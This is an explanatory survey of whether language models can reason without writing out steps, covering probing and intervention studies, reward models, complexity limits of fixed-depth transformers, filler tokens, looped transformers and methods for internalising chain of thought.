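# Can AI models use learned reasoning without writing it out?

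## What it means to use reasoning without writing it down

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many of these models do better on mathematics and logic when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, and the leading ones now learn from large amounts of such written reasoning. But the steps take time and money to generate, and some tasks don't allow them. For example, a model that scores other models' answers often outputs only a number. Latent reasoning means computing intermediate results inside the network and using them to reach an output, without writing them as text. It is hard to establish how much latent reasoning a model does, or how much of what it gained from written reasoning remains when it writes none, because different processes can produce the same correct answer.

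### Tokens, layers and written steps

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. To produce one token, the network runs once from input to output through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) explains that in a transformer, the usual design for language models, some parts of the stack move information between token positions and others process the information at each position. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for every position, called the hidden state, which the next layer takes as its input. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for each possible next token. The chosen token is added to the input, and the network runs again.

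Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes as text before its final answer. The model takes each written step back in as input, so later passes can build on it. A model that has to answer at once must compute the first token of its answer from the question in one pass.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, formally distinguish explicit from implicit reasoning. In both, a model given a question x first forms a trace of intermediate steps, z₁ to z_M, and then draws its answer from a distribution that depends on x and the trace. The reasoning is explicit if the model writes the trace out as text, and implicit, or latent, if it outputs only the answer. This definition is too broad, because the hidden trace can be any sequence of internal states, and every forward pass produces internal states. Read loosely, it counts a transformer as reasoning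 whenever it outputs any token. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, use a stricter definition, which limits implicit reasoning to inference that combines several pieces of information through intermediate links the model has to infer. This requires the model to form an intermediate result and the answer to depend on it.

Hidden states have room for such results. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a token carries about 15 bits of information, while a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers carries up to 40,960, about 2,700 times as much. These figures measure only capacity, so they don't show what a hidden state actually holds. Some experimental designs try to use this capacity directly. A continuous-thought model feeds its hidden states back in as input in place of written tokens, and a looped transformer passes its hidden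 states through the same layers several times. An ordinary transformer does neither, so any reasoning it doesn't write out has to fit into the forward passes it makes anyway.

### Three things that "using learned reasoning" can mean

If a model is asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and must answer immediately, it could arrive at "Austin" in at least three quite different ways.

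The model may have computed an intermediate result. In that case, its hidden states came to represent Texas at some layer, and later layers combined Texas with the request for a capital. This process is latent reasoning in the strict sense, and researchers call the unwritten intermediate result, Texas, the bridge entity. If the model learned the process from written steps in its training and now carries it out without writing them, it is called internalised reasoning.

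Or the model may have acted on a principle it absorbed in training. Suppose its training texts explained that a state's capital is often not its largest city, and why. A model trained on those explanations might answer "Austin" where it would otherwise have answered "Houston". The explanations already changed the network's weights during training, so they need not reappear in the hidden states as a step toward this answer.

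Judgement is a better example of an absorbed principle than geography. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post on training a model to rate critiques in a single forward pass, reports that the model's ratings moved closer to those of human experts on critiques it had not seen before. Style may explain part of the gain, since most of it came from spotting low-quality critiques, many of them written by models. But style cannot explain all of it, because the gain held up when the critiques were rewritten. The model had learned something like a standard of quality and applied it without writing out any reasoning. Because the model was trained to produce ratings, the result is better evidence that models can absorb standards than that they can absorb reasons.

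The remaining possibility is that the model recalls the answer, which is not reasoning. Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so a network can store a link between them that doesn't involve Texas. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives a less obvious example. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born can answer without finding the year if "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" occurred in the same training text.

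Like recall, a rule of thumb can let a model answer arithmetic problems correctly without having learned the arithmetic. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models doing arithmetic without writing out the steps treated operations as if their order made no difference. This shortcut works on problems built to a fixed template, even if the model hasn't memorised the answers, but performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the premises.

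A model can also use both reasoning and memory to produce a single word of output. Lindsey and colleagues put almost exactly the Dallas question to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, and found that it used two routes at once, one through Texas and one straight to the answer.

### What would count as evidence

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) observe in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* that when a model doesn't write out its thought process, it is hard to tell what happens in its hidden layers and whether that counts as reasoning. Researchers study this mainly by testing the model on new combinations, looking for the intermediate result, or altering that result.

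The behavioural approach is to ask a question that combines facts in a way the model cannot have seen. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* uses real facts, asking for instance which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The answer is radon, and few texts can have mentioned it together with Tesla. But nobody can be sure which combinations of real facts were in the training data, so in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a city). They trained models on the individual facts in all the chains, and for 450 chains also on the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 chains. A model that answers those correctly without writing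 out any reasoning has composed the two facts, since there was no answer to memorise.

When both facts were invented, all the models scored at chance without written steps, even though they recalled each fact and could combine them in writing. When only one fact was invented, models often succeeded without written steps. For example, models trained on the claim that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language, a combination no earlier text could have supplied. Balesni and colleagues warn that memorisation produces spurious successes and that artificial training set-ups produce spurious failures. Success on a combination that is certainly new is therefore strong evidence that a model combined the facts silently, while failure may only reflect how the experimenters trained the facts into the model.

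An easier variant edits existing problems. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) changed the numbers in mathematics problems and counted how often models still gave the old answer, which would suggest they had memorized it. When the models wrote no new reasoning, they gave the old answer in roughly 30% of cases. The paper concludes that models largely recompute. That seems a little hasty, because a model that doesn't repeat the old answer may still have failed to compute the new one. Rewording the problems gave the conclusion some further support. In most settings, at least one of ten attempts was right on more than 70% of the reworded problems, so the models were not simply matching the original wording.

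Another approach is to look for the intermediate result inside the model. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". They then checked whether the network internally identified the singer, Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt never names. Such searches often use a probe, a simple program trained to detect a given item, such as Texas in the Dallas question, from the model's hidden states.

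However, a network that represents Texas does not necessarily use it to answer the question. It might represent Texas whenever Dallas appears, as one association among many, and reach its answer another way. Pan and colleagues cite such a case, in which LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply it to the second half of the question.

The most telling experiment is to change the intermediate result and see whether the answer changes accordingly. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues for this approach in continuous-thought models, where probes yield only correlations. It treats each latent step as a variable, sets that variable by hand and measures the effect on the output. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) first compares the content of latent steps with that of written ones, then manipulates the latent steps. In the Dallas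 case, when Lindsey and colleagues replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered "Sacramento", which a stored link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain. An unchanged answer would have been harder to interpret, because a parallel shortcut could still have produced "Austin" even if the model was also using the intermediate step through Texas.

Probes and interventions are better suited to studying silent computation than absorbed principles, which may not correspond to any single item in the hidden states. For principles, the best evidence comes from comparing two models whose training differs in one respect. One learns from examples with written explanations, called rationales, and the other from the same examples without them. If the two then behave differently on new cases, with neither writing any reasoning, the rationales caused the difference.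 Claims about internalised reasoning need this comparison too, because a probe might find an intermediate step such as "Texas", and an intervention might show that it affects the answer, even in a network that never saw a worked solution and learned the routine from ordinary prose.

### Reward models, and why some of them judge without text

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers. Developers use the scores to train the language model further, pick the best of several candidate answers, or filter training data (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). Before giving its verdict, a reward model may write anything from nothing to a full critique.

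A scalar reward model outputs a score without writing any text. To build one, developers take a pretrained language model, remove the part that turns hidden states into next-token probabilities, and attach a small "head" that turns a hidden state into one number, the score. In its simplest form, the head just multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products.

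The usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a human (or a stronger model) preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to those choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, and a single score has no fixed meaning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, writes the same formula as e^r_A divided by the sum of e^r_A and e^r_B. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm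 of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the penalty is about 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. When the data are solutions marked right or wrong, developers often train the scorer as a classifier instead.

A generative reward model gives its verdict as text, but it need not write out its reasoning first. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) built versions with and without written reasoning in *Generative Verifiers*. Their direct verifier reads a problem, a proposed solution and a question asking whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability it assigns to the token "Yes". It writes no reasoning, so it has to do any checking before it produces that token. Their chain-of-thought verifier writes out a check of the solution before answering yes or no. To reduce the effect of mistakes in any single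 check, they sampled 32 checks and averaged the probability of "Yes".

In one of their examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 for one streaming service plus $10 each for two others, with 20% off the pair, so he saves $34. The proposed solution left out the word "each", priced the pair at $8 instead of $16, and gave the savings as $42. A verifier that outputs only a score gave this solution 0.999 out of 1, while the verifier that wrote out its checks found the error and gave it 0.0015. The example was selected, so it doesn't show how the two verifiers compare on average, but it does show the kind of error a written check can catch.

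The label "generative" is not enough to determine whether a reward model reasons in writing; one has to check what the model writes before its verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides generative reward models into probability-based ones, which use a token's probability as the score, and critique-based ones, which write feedback. Zhang and colleagues' chain-of-thought verifier does both. The reward models that Ankner, Paul and colleagues describe in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024) also combine approaches, writing a critique and then passing it to a scalar head.

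The scalar model is the clearest case of judgement without text. As Ankner and colleagues point out, it has to do all its reasoning about an answer's quality implicitly, within a single forward pass. A language model told to answer immediately still writes an answer, and a long answer gives it many passes and some chance to work things out along the way. A scalar model can't do this because it lacks the part that would produce words. People may prefer an answer for good reasons, such as an arithmetic error in the other one, but the model's training data record only the choice. If the model ends up sensitive to those reasons, the sensitivity lies in its weights and hidden states.

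A scalar model writes no text, but the answer it scores may contain another model's full chain of thought, so it can use steps it did not have to work out. The absence of written text also doesn't prove that the model is reasoning. As with the Dallas question, the result is ambiguous: a score that agrees with human choices could come from a silent check of the sum, a learned standard of good work, or a crude cue such as length.

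The phrase "implicit reward model" means something else entirely. It refers to a reward derived from a language model's own probabilities, and Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the formula in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*:

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, usually the same model before training, and β is a fixed positive constant. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response 20 times as likely, its reward is about 0.3. The reward is implicit in that the model has no separate head built to produce it. In one survey, Liu and colleagues use "implicit" both for rewards of this type and for the unwritten reasoning of models that output only a score.

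Confusing the two senses would also lead readers to apply findings about one to the other. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models and ordinary scalar ones from the same language models on the same data, and found that the implicit ones relied more on the specific tokens in a response and generalized worse to paraphrases and translations. That is a weakness of rewards computed from token probabilities, not evidence about whether a scalar model can reason silently.

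## What theory allows a network to compute before it writes

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or circuitry they require, sets limits on what a network can compute in one forward pass. The main limit is the number of layers, which restricts how many steps can each depend on the result of the one before.

### Eight shuffles in three rounds

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and shuffles the cups eight times. A model reads the list of shuffles and must name the ball's final position. The obvious method is to go through the shuffles in order, using the ball's position after each one to work out its position after the next. This takes eight steps, and each step after the first needs the result of the previous one.

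In a transformer, each such step takes at least one layer. A layer works on all token positions at once, but it can read only what the layer below produced. Layer 11 can use a result that first appears in layer 10, but layer 9 never can. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Ceiling of a Task* that information travels at most L steps in one pass through L layers.

The network can find the ball in fewer sequential steps by combining shuffles. Two consecutive shuffles have the same effect as a single shuffle, which the network can work out without knowing where the ball is. For example, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 moves the cup at 1 to 3, the cup at 2 to 1 and the cup at 3 to 2. In the first round, the network combines shuffles 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, all at the same time. The second round combines those four results into two, and the third combines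 the two into one, which gives the ball's final position from its starting position. This takes seven combinations but only three rounds. Doubling the number of shuffles adds one round, so 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers can carry out this pairing method for shuffles and any other system with a fixed, finite number of states. The construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n shuffles, where the brackets mean rounding up. Eight shuffles need 17 layers, so pairing saves no layers for so few. For 1,024 shuffles it needs 45 layers, whereas following the ball would need at least 1,024. A model with 32 layers, a common depth for smaller language models, can handle 64 shuffles, and one with 80 layers can handle about 262,000. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 shuffles for these depths because it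 leaves out the rounding.

They also trained networks on the task, using 60 of the 120 possible shuffles of five cups, and measured how far into a list each network stayed at least 95% accurate. Between 6 and 24 layers, doubling that distance took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. Networks trained by He and colleagues got further with fewer layers, tracking about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, so a trained layer can evidently do more than one round's work. The formula gives a sufficient depth, but a network may need fewer layers.

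### The limit on a fixed stack

If the number of layers stays fixed and the list keeps growing, the network should eventually fail. The formal version of this claim concerns TC⁰, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Each gate can read any number of inputs and compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰.

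Because majority gates can count, such circuits can add up a long list of numbers at once. If every shuffle moved all the cups a few places round a circle, the order of the moves wouldn't matter and a fixed number of layers could total them. Ordinary shuffles of five cups are harder because their order does matter, although circuits of fixed depth can still handle four cups or fewer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the five-cup problem is among the hardest in a larger class, NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. If a TC⁰ circuit could solve it, the two classes would be the same. Complexity theorists widely believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it, so the claim that a fixed stack of layers must fail on long lists of shuffles rests on that conjecture.

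Making the network wider doesn't remove the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. When they held the network at six layers and varied its width from 128 to 1,024, each doubling let it track only about seven more shuffles.

The large storage capacity that Zhu and colleagues estimated for hidden states is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning they support. Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so recording the state of the game takes seven bits, less than a single token can hold. A network that fails on a long list has plenty of space to store the answer but too few layers to compute it. Stored information also helps only if a later layer can read it and combine it with something else, and each combination uses up some of the network's layers.

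### What a written step adds

Writing a token gets around the limit because the token enters the first layer on the next pass. Once a model has written that the ball is under cup 3, the next pass starts with that fact and can use all its layers for the next shuffle. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

Their main theorem shows that a transformer of fixed depth can reproduce any circuit of T AND, OR and NOT gates by writing T tokens, one per gate. In each pass, attention fetches the values of a gate's inputs, the rest of the network computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output for later passes to use. The proof allows a different network for each input length, whereas real models use the same network for all lengths, but it realistically assumes only a fixed number of bits of numerical precision.

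How much a model gains depends on how many steps it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for different rates of growth:

- If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can track any system with finitely many states, including the cups.
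- If it may grow as any polynomial in the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The positive results assume an idealised transformer whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. It spreads its attention evenly over the best-matching tokens, ignores the rest, and normalises hidden states in a slightly non-standard way. The upper limits hold without those changes to attention and normalisation.

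A logarithmic number of written steps adds little to what a network can compute, although a logarithmic number of extra layers adds a lot. Li and colleagues explain that a short chain has few possible contents. For example, ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 make 1,024 possible chains. A shallow circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. This method doesn't work for layers, because a layer passes on far more than one symbol.

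Written steps could also help simply because they give a network more to learn from. Li and colleagues controlled for this in an experiment on tracking five items through a list of shuffles. One group of networks learned only the final answer. A second learned to output the arrangement after each shuffle but could not read those outputs back. A third wrote the arrangements and did read them back. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than picking one of five positions at random. Only the third group solved the task well, although the second had learned from the same intermediate results.

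These results imply that a reward model can score a worked solution much more easily than a bare answer. If a solution lists the ball's position after each of the eight shuffles, the model can check all eight moves at the same time, because each check needs only the previous position and one shuffle. He and colleagues make this point about models that grade reasoning in one pass. Such a model can check a chain of reasoning if each step follows from the input and a few earlier steps by a shallow computation. It cannot reliably check a step that leaves out a long calculation, and if it sees only a final answer, it has to solve the problem itself.

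The limit also applies to internalised reasoning. He and colleagues note that a network that learned from written steps and now answers in one pass is still a shallow circuit. So is a network that takes a fixed number of latent steps. Training on reasoning can change which shallow computation the network performs, but it can't add layers.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer, give the network more passes without any written content. They let it do more computation in parallel, because each dot adds a position with its own hidden states, which later positions can use layer by layer. They don't add serial depth, because each dot is a symbol chosen in advance and so carries nothing from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next.

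In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found a task for which that room is enough. The network reads a list of short digit strings and decides whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, without carrying, so that 10 counts as 0. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 are both 10. The number of triples grows with the cube of the list's length, while one attention layer compares only pairs. Each dot can add up one pair, the next layer can look for a third string that completes it, and the final position can check whether any dot found a match.

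"Let's Think Dot by Dot" describes a four-layer network with 34 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. On lists of twelve three-digit strings, it reached 100% accuracy when dots preceded its answer. Without dots it reached 66%, which is close to guessing, even though that version trained for five times as long. To check that the network was using the dots to compute the answer, the researchers froze a trained network, retrained only its last attention layer and removed dots. Accuracy fell as they removed more.

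The network learned this only when its training data also included written solutions. When it trained only on problems with dots, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs. The successful networks trained on an even mixture of dots and written solutions, and the solutions listed the sum of every pair, which can be computed in any order. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help. In eight of nine runs with those solutions, the network stayed at the level it reached without dots, and in the ninth it hardly used the dots. This is a small, clean case of internalised reasoning, and it suggests that a network can learn to carry out a written procedure without writing it out only if the procedure can run in parallel.

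Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, though *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports gains in the newer DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In theory these gains are limited, because a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens can still solve only problems in TC⁰. On the cup problem, He and colleagues tested this limit with networks that had learned to write out every step and were right every time on lists of up to 128 shuffles. When filler replaced the written steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 arrangements.

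### Looping the layers

A looped transformer adds depth without writing by running the same block of layers repeatedly. Each pass sends its result from the top of the block back to the bottom. Writing a token also makes a result available to the lower layers, but first reduces it to one word.

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) compared a block of k layers looped L times with an ordinary network of k × L separate layers. The two do the same amount of computation, but the ordinary network has L times as many parameters in its layers. The researchers trained both on three tasks, without written steps. The first was adding 32 three-digit numbers. The second was hopping 32 times through a string of letters, where each hop finds an earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. The third was solving arithmetic problems built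 like school word problems but written in symbols.

| Task | One layer, used once | One layer, looped | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100% (12 layers) |
| 32 hops | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Symbolic arithmetic problems | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

On these tasks, depth mattered and the extra parameters hardly did. The result partly held for language models of up to a billion parameters. Looped models predicted text less well than full-sized models of equal depth, but they came much closer on reasoning tasks than on tasks that depend on memorised facts. Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped model can simulate T steps of written reasoning with T loops.

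Some problems need far fewer loops. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a looped transformer can decide whether a network of n points contains a path between two given points, and that the number of loops it needs grows only with the logarithm of n. The problem resembles following a chain of inferences from a premise to a conclusion. Each loop doubles the length of path the model can recognise. For example, two points are within eight links of each other if some midpoint is within four links of both. To test every midpoint at once, the construction uses n³ filler tokens. By their formula, 32 layers can handle 128 points, but only with about two million filler tokens.

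A model that loops a fixed number of times is equivalent to a deeper fixed stack of layers, so the number of loops has to grow with the input to get past TC⁰. Even then, some problems don't seem to break up into pairs. If a standard conjecture is true, a logarithmic number of loops is not enough to solve systems of linear equations or work out the output of an arbitrary circuit, though a model can do both with polynomially many written steps.

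### A solution that fits may never be learned

The negative results apply to every transformer that meets their assumptions, however it was trained, but only once the input is long enough relative to the network's depth. The positive results show only that some setting of the weights solves the problem, and training often fails to find that setting.

He and colleagues trained networks on several kinds of moves. One kind is mathematically simpler than shuffles of five cups, and a shallow circuit can solve it correctly for lists of any length. On lists of 128 moves, networks that didn't write out steps got a quarter of the answers right. They had learned the part of the problem in which order doesn't matter and were guessing the rest.

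In another experiment by He and colleagues, networks wrote down only every k-th arrangement, so they had to combine the few shuffles in between silently. Four-layer networks are deep enough to do this, since others of that depth tracked about 30 shuffles without writing. Yet every network that skipped arrangements stayed at chance, and only those that wrote every one succeeded. The failure therefore seems to come from training rather than from a lack of depth. The researchers take the result as evidence that a chain must grow with the input, but a chain that records every second arrangement also grows with the input.

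The same doubt applies to their test of Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models. They described the moves in words, as rotations of an object, and included a table of what each rotation does. With four rotations, the largest model was right 62% of the time when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, no model exceeded 3% at any length. That is close to guessing, which the theory predicts for long lists, but four moves is a short list for models with dozens of layers. The models also did equally badly on the kinds of moves that shallow circuits can handle. At this length, they were most likely limited by what they had learned to do in one pass, rather than by what one pass can compute.

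## Training experiments that remove the written steps

Researchers train a model on worked solutions, then test it with the steps removed to see whether it can still use what it learned from them. They compare its score with that of a model that writes its steps to measure how much accuracy it loses without them. They also compare its score with that of a model trained only on questions and answers, to see whether the worked solutions taught it anything it can use without writing out steps.

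Most of these experiments use multiplication of long numbers or GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The early experiments used models that are tiny by the standards of late 2026, but later methods still build on those experiments' designs.

### Copying a teacher's hidden states

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "implicit chain of thought" for a model that learns from written steps but doesn't write them when used. The method uses three networks, a teacher, a student and an emulator, all based on OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

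First, they trained the teacher to write out its steps before the answer. The teacher has a hidden state at each layer for each token. The researchers kept one state per layer, taking states from later steps as they moved up the layers. Next, they trained the student to answer with those states inserted into its own layers, in place of written steps. Using the teacher at test time would still require writing out the steps, so they trained the emulator to predict the same states from the question alone. Finally, they connected the emulator to the student and trained the pair on correct answers.

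GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly 97% of the time this way, compared with 100% when it wrote out the steps and 29% when it was trained on answers alone. The gain depended on which of the teacher's states the researchers used. When they took every state from the first token, before the teacher had written any step, accuracy was 29.9%, about the same as with no teacher.

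With five-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small reached 10%, while GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, reached 96%. Deng and colleagues suggested that the smaller model had too few layers for the calculation. But GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, scored 1% after training on answers alone, so extra layers were not enough by themselves.

The method worked less well on GSM8K, where GPT-2 Medium scored 22%, compared with 17% for answers alone and 44% with written steps. One difficulty is that a word problem can have several correct solutions. If someone has 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher may write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and an emulator trained to match both will predict a useless average of the two. Letting the emulator choose among several candidate states raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy from 11.2% to 20.2% on held-out problems.

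The last stage of training mattered at least as much. It raised the share of problems solved by the connected system based on GPT-2 Medium from 9.4% to 21.9%. But this stage used only answers, and the emulator's predictions stopped resembling the teacher's steps. The teacher's reasoning seems to have been a useful starting point from which the system learned a different method.

### Deleting the steps a few tokens at a time

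Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced the three networks with one. Their method, stepwise internalisation, starts with a model that writes all its steps and gradually deletes those steps from the training examples, beginning with the first. The model keeps training throughout, so at each stage it has to make up for only a little missing text.

The usual way to multiply 12 × 34 is to add 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which gives 408. The researchers wrote numbers with the last digit first because that order is easier for the model, so 48 becomes 8 4, 360 becomes 0 6 3, and 408 becomes 8 0 4.

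| Stage | Steps the model learns to write | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

In the real experiments, the schedule removed eight tokens in each pass through the training data. The worked solution for two nine-digit numbers has 246 tokens, so removing all of it took about 31 passes.

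GPT-2 Small trained this way scored 100% on four-digit multiplication, 95% on five and seven digits, and 99% on nine. When trained on answers alone, it scored 29% on four digits, 1% on five, and zero on the longer problems. The same 12 layers were enough for five-digit multiplication, so the earlier failure came from the training method.

Twelve layers can replace 246 tokens of working because the partial products can be added in any order. The written method adds them one after another, but the theory of fixed-depth circuits shows that a shallow network can add a long list of numbers in parallel. The model also gets some help from writing the answer, since a product of two nine-digit numbers has 17 or 18 digits and the model produces each in a separate forward pass that can use the earlier digits. Its success therefore doesn't show that a network can internalise a long calculation in which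 every step depends on the one before.

An answers-only score of zero shows only that one particular set of answers was not enough to teach silent multiplication, not that written steps are the only way to teach it. Deng and colleagues mention another project that trained GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps, by mixing shorter and longer problems in the training data.

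The training is also fragile. Deleting a token changes the task abruptly, so the researchers reset the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, after each deletion. About 2% of the time, they also removed more tokens than the schedule required, to prepare the model for the next stage. Without either measure, accuracy on seven-digit problems collapsed during training and never fully recovered. Training also failed when they removed 16 tokens per pass instead of eight. Success could also depend on chance. Of two runs on nine-digit problems that differed only in their random seed, only one solved the task after the last step was removed.

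Deleting from the end of the solution worked much worse than deleting from the beginning. The researchers suspect that the network can spread the work of the early steps across all the positions of the question, but must do the late steps, which depend on the early ones, in the few positions left before the answer.

At eleven digits, GPT-2 Small could no longer internalise the whole solution, and its accuracy fell to zero when all the written steps were removed. When only some were removed, its accuracy stayed above 70% and it ran four times as fast as when it wrote out the full solution.

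GSM8K is a harder test of whether the method works generally, because the problems vary and the answer is usually a single number. Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, scored 51% after the steps were removed, compared with 38% when trained on answers alone and 68% when it wrote the steps out. Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 31% after the steps were removed, only three points more than when trained on answers alone, although it reached 74% with written steps.

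### Learning to explain as a side task

The methods above try to make a network carry out a procedure silently. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, instead used explanations as extra lessons. They had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write a rationale for each training example. They then trained T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters, on two tasks. When a question carries the tag "label", the model gives the answer, and when it carries the tag "rationale", it writes the explanation. Training minimises the sum of the two errors:

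total loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss

where λ sets how much the explanations count. At test time, the researchers used only the "label" tag, so the model answered without explaining. They compared it with one trained on answers alone and one that wrote a rationale before every answer.

| Task | Answers alone | Rationale written first | Rationale as a side task |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 88.4% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
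| ANLI (a harder version of the same task) | 43.6% | 43.5% | 49.6% |
| CQA (common-sense questions) | 62.2% | 61.4% | 63.3% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 62.6% | 63.0% | 65.5% |

The silent model did best on all four datasets, though only the gain on ANLI is large. Its advantage was clearer when training data were scarce. On e-SNLI, training it with rationales on an eighth of the examples worked better than training it without rationales on all of them.

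T5's gains shrank on every task when the rationales came from GPT-NeoX, a much smaller model with 20 billion parameters. This suggests that the quality of the explanations mattered, and that the gains didn't come just from training on extra text. But the method doesn't require the network to go through the explanation before it answers. The network uses the same weights to explain and to answer, so learning to explain can change which features of a question it picks up. This is closer to absorbing a principle than to learning to carry out a sequence of steps internally.

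### Replacing steps with continuous thoughts

Stepwise internalisation removes the written steps and the forward passes that produced them. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), a method that removes the text but keeps some of the passes. It trains a continuous-thought model, which feeds its last layer's hidden state back in as its next input.

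Training starts with complete written solutions. On GSM8K, the first stage replaced the first written step with two continuous thoughts, the second stage replaced two steps with four, and the third replaced three steps with six. A final stage kept the six thoughts and deleted any text that was left. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the loss for stage k as

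L = −log p(steps k+1 to M | question, latent state after k thoughts)

for a solution with M steps and one thought per step. Nothing in this formula tells the network what its thoughts should contain. As Hao and colleagues point out, it encourages thoughts that help predict the remaining text, and these need not preserve the steps they replaced.

GPT-2 reached 34.1% on GSM8K with six continuous thoughts, compared with 16.5% when trained on answers alone and 42.9% when trained to write out its steps. To test whether the extra passes alone explained the gain, Hao and colleagues trained the same design without starting from written steps and gradually removing them. It scored 14.4%, slightly below training on answers alone, so the extra passes helped only when written solutions had guided training.

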